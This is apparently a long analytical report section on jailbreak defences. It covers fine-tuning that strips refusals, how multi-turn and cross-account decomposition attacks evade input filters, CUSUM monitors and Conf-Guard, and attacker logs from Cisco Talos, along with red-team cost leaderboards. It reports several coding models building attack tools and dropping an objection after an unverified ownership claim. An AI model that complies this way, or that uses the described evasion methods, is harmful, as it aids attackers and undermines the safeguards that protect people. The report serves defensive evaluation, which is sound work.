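Anyone who can train a model further can remove its refusals without any conversation. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six parameter updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens of its replies. Qi and colleagues describe the cost of such an attack as negligible. Arditi and colleagues' edit needs neither further training nor examples of harmful answers, and it barely affects the model's other abilities.

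Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Earlier studies that Qi and colleagues cite found that this sometimes happens even with harmless data, so a deployer that adapts an open-weight model for customer service should test its safety again afterwards. Qi and colleagues also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the first tokens of a response change, which preserves more of the refusals. A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method, but it doesn't protect against someone who runs the training themselves.

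The ease of removing refusals is the best established weakness in this section, because the experiments are simple and the effects are huge. It is also the only one that depends entirely on being able to edit the model's parameters, which users of a hosted model can't do. For an attacker with an open-weight model, better refusal training may add only a little work.

### How far these failures apply to newer models

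Defenders of built-in resistance can fairly object that most of this evidence comes from small or old models. The experiments on shallow refusals, refusal directions and multi-turn representations mainly used open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Researchers can't repeat them on closed models without access to the activations. Newer models can be much more resistant, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra and Cisco's for Claude Opus 4.5 show, so none of the causes described here can be a fixed limit on what training can achieve.

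Multi-turn training has also greatly improved resistance to the attacks that researchers tried, but it may not protect against attacks that the training didn't cover. Circuit breakers looked excellent until people attacked them in a chat, and something similar could happen to methods that now look good against Crescendo or X-Teaming. New defences should therefore be tested by skilled people as well as programs, though Li, Han and colleagues note that human testing costs orders of magnitude more.

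These failures don't show that external safeguards would do better. Conventional guard models let many multi-turn attacks through in Gong and colleagues' tests, and experts broke one version of Anthropic's classifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested classifiers that read the model's activations, much as a linear probe does. These were almost perfect on single prompts but labelled most of the harmful text at the end of a Crescendo conversation as harmless. An external safeguard that uses a probe trained only on single prompts could have the same problem.

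## Whether external safeguards can detect harm spread over turns

A safeguard that checks one message at a time can let through every message in an attack. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this failure conversational risk accumulation. A safeguard that remembers earlier messages might do better because it can add up weak signs of an attack, but one such monitor missed nearly nine in ten successful attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), which tested it in August along with five other defences.

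### An audit of six input-side defences

Pratap and colleagues audited six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They ran the models on their own workstation, with no provider filtering the traffic, and collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. All six defences work on the input, and anyone can add them to a model without retraining it. The tests produced 13,800 records across all settings. Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what pattern would appear if the assumption were false, which makes their explanations more credible than ones fitted afterwards.

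Most of these defences date from when the best-known automated attacks added a string of odd characters to a request. The audit's prompts are fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on single prompts for the two models that failed at least once without a defence. It leaves out the other four, which refused all 100 prompts.

| Defence | How it works | Mean ASR, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Models with a higher ASR than undefended |
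|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% | 24% | 56% | – |
| SmoothLLM | Changes a tenth of the characters in ten copies, then takes a majority vote | 15.17% | 38% | 49% | 2 |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and runs a safety filter on the rest | 13.16% | 20% | 43% | 3 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens in seven copies, has the model fill them in, then takes a majority vote | 10.66% | 36% | 28% | 1 |
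| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven times, then takes a majority vote | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% | 3 |
| Perplexity filtering | Flags statistically unusual text | 11.53% | 11% | 52% | 2 |

No defence moved the mean by more than 2.67 percentage points. The reasons are fairly clear. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>) ).

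A perplexity filter flags text that a language model rates as improbable. If the model gives every token a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10. Machine-made attack strings often score above 1,000, but a fluent jailbreak scores no higher than ordinary writing, and the filter flagged none of 3,000 records. The paper that introduced the filter had already warned that it fails on prompts written by people. Erase-and-Check had the same attack success rate (ASR) whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, because the harmful meaning of a role-play runs through the whole text. Paraphrasing the prompt doesn't remove the attack either, because it preserves that meaning.

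In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the ASR was higher than without a defence, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe. Their evidence is weak. Five of the eleven increases occurred with Erase-and-Check and perplexity filtering, which can only block a prompt and so shouldn't be able to cause a jailbreak. Gemma's ASR, for example, rose from 0% to 5% with the filter that never flagged a prompt. Those increases probably come from random variation between runs or from errors in judging. The largest increase, for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so one or two such results are expected among 30 comparisons. The reduction in Granite's ASR with Self-Denoised Smoothing is much harder to attribute to chance.

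### A monitor that adds up evidence

The sixth defence, a sequential monitor, is meant for exactly the kind of attack in which no single message looks harmful. It keeps a running total, *G*, and updates it after each turn:

G<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, G<sub>*i*−1</sub> + ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>), starting from G<sub>0</sub> = 0.

ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> measures how suspicious turn *i* is. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier that turn's harm score would be in an attack than in a harmless conversation. A score three times as likely in an attack adds about 1.1, and one three times as likely in a harmless conversation subtracts about 1.1. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold *h*. Because the total can't fall below zero, an attacker can't build up credit by chatting harmlessly for an hour first.

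Suppose the alarm threshold *h* is 3. Turns that score 1.2, 1.5 and 0.9 bring the total to 1.2, 2.7 and 3.6, so the alarm goes off at the third turn, although no single turn scored more than half the threshold. Scores of −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3 give totals of 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, because the total can't fall below 0. These totals stay well below the threshold, so the alarm doesn't go off.

Statisticians call this rule CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Among rules with the same rate of false alarms, it has essentially the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change, provided the scores average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins. If each message in an attack looks as innocent as ordinary conversation, the scores don't average above zero, and adding them up doesn't help detect the attack.

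Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn conversations with each model, splitting harmful goals into innocent-looking parts.

| Model | Single-prompt ASR, no defence | Four-turn ASR, with the monitor | Conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
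| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |

Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged 306 of these, a recall of 12.11%, and 523 (15.1%) of the 3,474 conversations that Pratap and colleagues count as clean. Flagging the same number of conversations at random would have caught slightly more of the jailbreaks.

### How far to trust the audit

The biggest gap in the audit is that nobody ran the same conversations without the monitor, so the results can't show how many attacks the monitor prevented, if any. Pratap and colleagues list the multi-turn attack success rate as 28.8 points above the baseline, but that baseline comes from single prompts with different material.

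The 15.1% false-positive rate is also misleading. All 6,000 conversations appear to be attacks, so the "clean" ones are attacks that failed, and flagging them would usually be correct. If an alarm ended the conversation, as the rule describes, some of them may have failed because of the monitor. On the most generous reading, the monitor stopped all 523 of the "clean" conversations it flagged and also caught 306 of the attacks that succeeded. Its recall would then be 829 out of 3,049, or 27%, which is still poor. The audit doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users.

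A simple keyword scorer rated half of the monitored conversations and a language model rated the other half, but the published figures combine them. If the keyword scorer caught nothing and the jailbreaks were evenly divided, the language model would have caught about 24% of those it rated. The monitor also differs somewhat from the version its inventors tested, which reached a defence success rate of 93% on another benchmark. Their design doesn't specify how to add up evidence, so Pratap and colleagues supplied the CUSUM rule. They attribute the lower result to subtler attacks, but the change of rule and scorer could also have contributed.

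Another concern is the judge, Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier. Three people checked a subset of its labels. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the same classifier as a detector on four datasets, where it scored between 0.65 and 0.73 on a measure that gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Detecting jailbreaks and grading replies are different tasks, but errors by the judge could have shifted the ASRs considerably. They are less likely to explain the whole difference between OLMo's 5% and DeepSeek's 76%.

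The attackers in the audit used publicly available prompts and did not try to adapt to a defence. This limitation strengthens the audit's finding, because the defences failed a fairly easy test.

### Model choice against defence choice

On single prompts, Pratap and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. Without any defence, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 56% depending on the model. With the best defence, Granite's rate was still 28%, whereas four other models refused every prompt without one. Someone choosing a model to run locally would therefore do better to pick a resistant one than to add one of these defences to a weak one.

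But a model's single-prompt results were a poor guide to its results in conversations. DeepSeek-R1 had a perfect record on single prompts but the worst ASR of the six in conversations, and only OLMo did well in both tests. The 70.7-point gap between models in conversations is larger than any difference a defence made on single prompts. This doesn't prove that the model matters more than the defence in conversations, because all six models had the same monitor. The audit also didn't include the strongest kind of external safeguard, a classifier applied to the model's output.

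### Why Anthropic's results can also hold

That omission explains much of why external safeguards look so weak here and so strong in Anthropic's tests. A monitor that reads only the user's messages has to infer where a series of innocent-looking questions is leading. An exchange classifier also reads the replies, so it can intervene when one is harmful, even if the questions seemed innocent.

Anthropic trained its classifiers for a few kinds of weapon, while the audit tested general-purpose wrappers with almost no training for any particular harm. The audit counts a conversation as jailbroken if the attacker gets the harmful help once, whereas Anthropic's red-teaming counted a high-risk vulnerability only when one attack worked on most of its questions. Anthropic's classifiers could therefore let through an occasional harmful answer and still do well.

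The results are therefore compatible. Input checks that use little compute do little against fluent multi-turn attacks, but compute-heavy classifiers that read both sides of the exchange can work much better in a narrow domain. It is not known whether such classifiers would do as well across every kind of harm in the audit.

### Reading the whole conversation

A detector can judge the accumulated conversation at each turn instead of adding up scores for separate turns. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* tested a detector on multi-turn conversations. With only the current message, the detector wrongly flagged 51.22% of harmless conversations and missed 6.34% of harmful ones. With all the user's messages so far, it wrongly flagged 21.95% and missed 4.23%. The percentages fit a test of 82 harmless conversations and 142 harmful ones, so the drop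 in false positives, from 42 to 18, is substantial. Still, wrongly flagging a fifth of harmless conversations is too many for a product that would interrupt them.

Some detectors perform worse when given more of the conversation, as NeMo Guardrails did when running on GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues found the same with a small version of Llama Guard. When they set it to halt 5% of harmless conversations, 22.6% of one set of automated attacks succeeded without the conversation history and 60.6% succeeded with it. The history made little difference on attacks written by people. More context seems to help only if the detector can use it well, and a small classifier may miss the one alarming message in a long, otherwise harmless exchange.

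### Conf-Guard and its guarantee

Operators usually choose an alarm threshold by trial and error, with no assurance about how many attacks will get through. Zhang and colleagues' system, Conf-Guard, takes any score that changes over a conversation and finds a threshold that limits the share of missed attacks.

After each turn, the safeguard calculates a score *s*, where a low score means the conversation looks dangerous. If *s* is at or below the threshold λ, it halts the conversation and withholds the latest reply. A higher λ makes the safeguard stricter.

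To set λ, the operator needs *n* malicious conversations, with a label showing where each first produced a harmful reply. The operator also chooses γ, the share of attacks to stop. Conf-Guard then picks the lowest λ for which

number of conversations halted in time ≥ γ(*n* + 1).

If γ, the target probability of halting a malicious conversation in time, is 95%, the safeguard has to halt at least 95 of 99 conversations before the harmful reply appears. This procedure comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns scores into guarantees without assuming how the scores are distributed. Zhang and colleagues prove that the safeguard will also halt a new malicious conversation in time with a probability of at least γ, which limits the attack success rate (ASR) to 1 − γ.

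If the new conversation comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to land in any place when all 100 are ranked by how strict λ must be to stop them. A threshold strict enough for the first 95 places will therefore stop it at least 95% of the time. The "+ 1" also explains why very small datasets are a problem. With 15 conversations, the rule for a γ of 95% requires stopping 15.2 of them, which is impossible, so Conf-Guard has to halt everything. Reaching 95% without halting everything takes at least 19 conversations.

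The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new conversations carries no information. This assumption allows turns within a conversation to depend on each other and an attacker to adapt from one message to the next, but it requires the attackers the system meets in use to resemble those in the calibration data. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring randomly chosen red teams to produce that data. But real attackers aren't a random sample from the same pool, and once the threshold is fixed, they can keep looking for a method that works.

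The researchers calibrated Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and then tested it on three others, including Crescendo. Conf-Guard's guarantee held in most of these cases but not all. They found no violations in the 78 tests where the attack strategies didn't change after calibration.

The guarantee does not limit false positives, so a system that halted every conversation immediately would satisfy it. Conf-Guard's usefulness therefore depends on its score, which Zhang and colleagues build from an existing classifier's estimate that a jailbreak has occurred and the latest turn's distance from its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless turns. They include distance on the theory that unusual text is more likely to be malicious.

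The researchers compared Conf-Guard with six existing classifiers, allowing each to halt 5% of harmless conversations. An automated attacker with 13 strategies produced some of the attacks. For the others, the researchers took conversations written by Scale AI's red-teamers and replayed the users' messages to a new model. In half the tests, they instructed the model to comply more readily so that it would stop fewer attacks by itself.

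| Attacker | Model's setting | ASR, best existing classifier | ASR, Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Normal | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| People | More compliant | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Normal | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | More compliant | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Normal | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | More compliant | 3.8% | 3.4% |

Conf-Guard did better in five of the six tests, but mostly by a small margin. Human-written attacks were much harder to catch than automated ones, and nearly half still worked on the compliant model. Each test had fewer than 100 of these conversations, so the rates have margins of error of roughly 9 to 11 points.

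One in 20 harmless conversations is also far too many for a popular product to halt. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit to 1%, the success rate of human-written attacks rose from 19.8% to 44.2% on the normal model and from 47.2% to 75.3% on the compliant one. Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure counts queries rather than conversations, but Conf-Guard clearly allows far more mistakes. It lets an operator predict how many attacks will get through under known conditions, which few other safeguards do, but it can't improve a weak detector.

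### What attackers' own logs show

These safeguards each examine one conversation, but attackers can spread a project over many, and there is now direct evidence that they do. AI coding tools log users' prompts on the computers that run them, and Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected logs that attackers had failed to protect. Its August 2026 analysis, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, describes logs from tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

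The researchers found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Many attackers claimed to own the target system, or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to find flaws. Others split risky work across sessions and files. The most elaborate case was Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions without human supervision. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the whole plan, and described the tasks in neutral language. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

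In other cases, models resisted, but too late or only briefly. One attacker was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, and the model began to object only after it had supplied the basic functions. By then the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. Another model described a bulk-mail campaign as close to phishing, then withdrew the objection after the attacker made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from. When a model refused a third attacker, the attacker switched to a model without safety training, which did the work.

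These logs are valuable because they come from real attacks, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Attackers who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than most, and Cisco Talos doesn't report how many requests the models refused overall. Its examples include models that repeatedly demanded proof of authorisation. It is also unclear from the logs whether a provider's classifier checked a request and passed it, or whether no classifier covered that type of request. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), a Cisco researcher advises "Don't trust model guardrails" and urges companies to log what AI agents do on their networks. Such logging would detect the attack at its target, whatever model the attacker used.

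### What account-level review can add

The cases in the logs suggest that a provider could connect the parts of a project by looking across conversations. One operator in the Cisco Talos study had 64 sessions, which a reviewer could have read together if they all belonged to one account. The cases also suggest that a provider could check a claim of authorisation once for the account, instead of leaving the model to accept or reject it in every chat.

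Attackers can make harm harder to detect by using several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which one model plans a cyberattack and gives small, ordinary-looking tasks to stronger models through separate accounts. A standard monitor, which sees one account's work at a time, caught this attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier ones. The planning model solved between 36.7% and 40% of a set of hard security exercises with the stronger models' help, and none without it.

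One defence looks for related requests across accounts. A standard monitor scores each request, and the system then groups it with earlier ones of similar meaning. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Since this happens rarely, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. In simulated traffic, the system caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the standard monitor. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse the same ones in different accounts. The advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic increased, which is a concern for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

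A system called TwinGate judges requests only by their meaning, ignoring which accounts sent them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *TwinGate* that it detected over 76% of harmful projects with a false positive rate below 0.2%. Four months later, the same lead researcher published a much less favourable test. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the pieces of 91 harmful programming tasks with harmless requests for the same code. At settings that let those harmless requests through, TwinGate blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

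The problem isn't specific to TwinGate. If an attacker and an honest user ask for the same piece of code, and both use new accounts, nothing in the request shows which of them will combine it with other pieces. A defender can then stop attacks only by also blocking honest users. For an attacker who gets one try at each piece, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest possible ASR is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D),

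where B is the number of harmless requests the defender blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. The 91 tasks need 365 pieces. If there is one harmless request for each piece, blocking one piece per task costs 91 harmless requests, or about 25%. A defender who may block only 1% can stop about 4% of the tasks.

External safeguards protect even less when attackers can retry. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, and none gave robust protection while blocking at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of other traffic. One policy, adapted from Brown and colleagues' approach, stopped no attacks within those limits. On unfamiliar types of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

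This is close to a worst case because it assumes that accounts are free, the provider can't link them, and honest users often ask for the same pieces from new accounts. When honest users had lasting, recognisable accounts, an ideal defender could stop every single-attempt attack by being suspicious of newcomers, while refusing only about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. But with those refusals limited to 1%, the attack success rate was 37% when attackers had two attempts and 92% when they had sixteen.

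Analyzing the text more closely can't solve this part of the problem, so Sun and colleagues recommend measures that supply other evidence or make attacks harder: reliable links between accounts, payment, limits on retries, and permissions that allow sensitive work only for a stated purpose. These measures may also require honest users to give up some privacy or prove who they are. They can't stop an attacker who switches to an unrestricted model, as one in the Cisco Talos logs did.

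## How much protection depends on the provider

One attacker in the Cisco Talos logs got around a refusal by switching to another model. Switching helps attackers more when companies protect their systems less evenly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two years of attacks on leading systems, made by arrangement with the developers. The institute's researchers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

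An expert needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one system, using an attack that was already public. Finding one in another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack. Companies defend against biological misuse most heavily.

This roughly fortyfold increase is real progress, but the Institute doesn't name the two systems or say whether one company made both. Some of the increase could therefore reflect a difference between companies rather than improvement over time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, gives examples of other gaps and calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

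| Comparison | Shorter attack time | Longer attack time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Latest models from two providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | 30 |

According to a summary published with the talk, open-weight models were also 15 times easier to break than closed ones. These ratios are single examples, probably chosen because they are striking, so they can't be ranked with any confidence. The third row is still a concern for a deployer worried mainly about fraud or harassment, because the provider's best safeguards may cover only biology. Even within a protected category, the Institute found some harmful requests that a system answered without any jailbreak.

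### Capability and effort

More capable models resisted attacks slightly better on average, but the trend was far too weak to explain a fortyfold difference. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, the science test mentioned earlier, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and found an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31). This means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance.

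Greater capability can even help the attacker, by widening the gap between what the model understands and what the smaller system monitoring it does.

The Institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing defences, and on which of its products get the best ones. The low R² is evidence against capability as the main cause, but it doesn't prove the Institute's explanation. Better evidence comes from the Institute's work with the companies. According to Davies, the team found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and worked with both companies to fix them, and the large gains came after companies added classifiers or extra training aimed at particular harms. But nobody has published a measure of effort to compare with the attack times.

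### Putting a price on an attack

FAR.AI measures resistance in dollars instead of hours. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the full technical report on its July 2026 comparison of four closed systems, whose headline results appeared earlier. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings, encodings and fixed follow-up messages, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

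Each attack then went through three rounds in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It first had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 in the domain. An attack that passed the last round counted as a universal jailbreak.

The headline price is simply the amount spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at an average of $58 implies total spending of about $3,700. The report also gives a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one:

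cost = *c* × [ K<sub>1</sub> + *s*(K − K<sub>1</sub>) ] × *n* × *r*.

Here *c* is the average price of a query. The attacker screens each candidate on K<sub>1</sub> = 8 requests, and the share *s* that pass go on to a total of K = 103 requests. That is enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. *n* is the number of candidates the attacker can expect to try before one passes both stages, and *r* raises the price when successful attacks are near-copies of each other.

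Suppose a query costs two cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and one in 50 passes both stages. Each candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries on average, so 50 candidates take 875 queries and cost $17.50. If *r* is 2, the estimate becomes $35.

| System | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-built attacks | Average spending per jailbreak | Careful estimate, by domain except biology |
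|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,200 |

The prices depend on how they are calculated. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by simple division, at $24, but the most expensive of the four that broke by the careful estimate, at $206. Gemini's price is under $300 only by simple division. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. However, the order of the systems stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

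The $14,000 figure is better treated as the limit of what the test could detect. The formula should give a different minimum for each system, because their prices per query differ, but the report lists the same $14,200 for all 12 combinations of system and domain that didn't break. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which could still mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million attack combinations.

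The expert-built attacks are stronger evidence that the systems differ. In at least one domain, 77% of them were universal jailbreaks against Grok and 46% against Gemini, but none were against Claude or GPT. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged Claude and GPT, because they ran at a medium reasoning setting in the first round, while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest.

### Why two systems held

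Timm and colleagues credit the results for Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on layered defences, starting with Anthropic's classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered safeguards in July 2025. This explanation is plausible and fits GPT-5.6 Sol's low refusal rate when OpenAI tested the model alone. But FAR.AI attacked each system from outside, so it could not see which layer stopped an attack. All four models refused almost every harmful request sent without a jailbreak, so a failure to recognise such requests doesn't explain the weaker results.

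The biology results appear to support the Institute's point about effort, since even Grok and Gemini had no universal jailbreaks in that domain. The previous Grok model had ten, so xAI seems to have fixed the problem there while leaving the other four domains about as weak as before, or weaker.

The automatic judge may have made the biology results look better than they were. Human reviewers found that it had missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in the sample. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with about 48, short of the 54 needed to count as universal. The improvement is probably real, because the judge still counted ten attacks on the older Grok as universal, and it may miss fewer replies when an attack works very well. But finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the judge missed only 11%.

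The test also provides little evidence about conversations. Each attack was one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up that stayed the same whatever the model replied. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, partly because they cost much more to run. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was not the hardest possible test. So the result for Claude and GPT doesn't contradict the UK Institute's record of breaking every system it tested, because the Institute's experts could spend hours changing their approach.

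### A minimum standard

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It asks that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard sets the outcome and leaves the method to the developer, but the report recommends several measures:

- monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and its internal activations
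- filtering inputs and outputs separately, with the conversation history taken into account
- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
- testing combinations of attacks as well as single ones

FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that falling short is a choice rather than a technical necessity, because developers already use these defences in products. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

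A developer can train against a fixed list and stay vulnerable to everything else. FAR.AI plans to revise the list and says that meeting the standard doesn't make a system secure. In particular, a system could meet version 1.0 and still fail against a multi-turn attacker who adapts. The standard is more useful for identifying bad safeguards than for choosing between good ones.

### Later rankings

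More recent tests show a smaller gap between some of the same companies. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, which also sells AI defences, measures the chance that one attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, using both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

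In a public contest that Gray Swan ran that month with 24 models, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be about 6% and 91%, respectively.

A company's position can also change quickly. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026), by F5, a security vendor with its own index, ranked the newly added Grok 4.5 last in August and Claude Fable 5 first. F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. If the index is right, a provider can go from worst to nearly best within months, as one would expect if effort matters most. In that case, deployers also shouldn't choose a provider based on its reputation or an old ranking.

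Comparisons between closed and open-weight models need particular care because the test conditions can differ. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through the developer's own service and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker could do with each, but it compares a whole system with a model alone. An open-weight model deployed with good filters may resist attacks better than its score suggests.

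### The Claude Fable 5 case

Events in June 2026 showed how a provider's control can affect its customers. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answering in its place when classifiers intervened. The company gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material in this margin, such as ordinary defensive security work, rather than the dangerous material beyond it. The margin was larger than for any earlier model, and Anthropic expected it to annoy users.

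Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the ban covered Anthropic staff who weren't US citizens. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

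Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was minor. It tested weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic was describing a failure in its own product, and it had a strong interest in getting the controls lifted.

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's involvement and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

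The 99% figure is for one known technique and doesn't measure how often other attacks work. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so we can't judge whether the tradeoff was a good one. The case does confirm that external safeguards can be added quickly. Less than three weeks passed between the controls and the return, including the negotiations, and Anthropic didn't have to retrain the model.

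Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar rating system.

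The US government intervened with OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The same summer, AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* covered the government's decision to restrict access to GPT-5.6.

### The November pause

On November 30, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to ensure safety and security measures keep up with development. Customers keep the models they already have.

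At the same time, Anthropic announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident was behind it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei also said that the delay could grow if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

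The release pause is the more informative decision for comparing the two defences. A company with some of the strongest published results for both doesn't think its current filters are good enough for its next models, and it isn't relying on the models' own refusals to make up the difference. But this was one company's voluntary choice, and the company can reverse it. Customers had no part in the decision, and a competitor with weaker filters is free to release any model it likes.

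### What a deployer controls

For its chat assistant, the travel company could rent a closed model directly from the provider, rent the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

| | Closed model from its provider | Closed model through a cloud company | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings such as reasoning and the system prompt | Deployer, within the options on offer | Deployer, within the options the cloud company passes on | Deployer |
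| Harms that the built-in filters cover | Provider | Provider, cloud company or both | No filters unless the deployer adds them |
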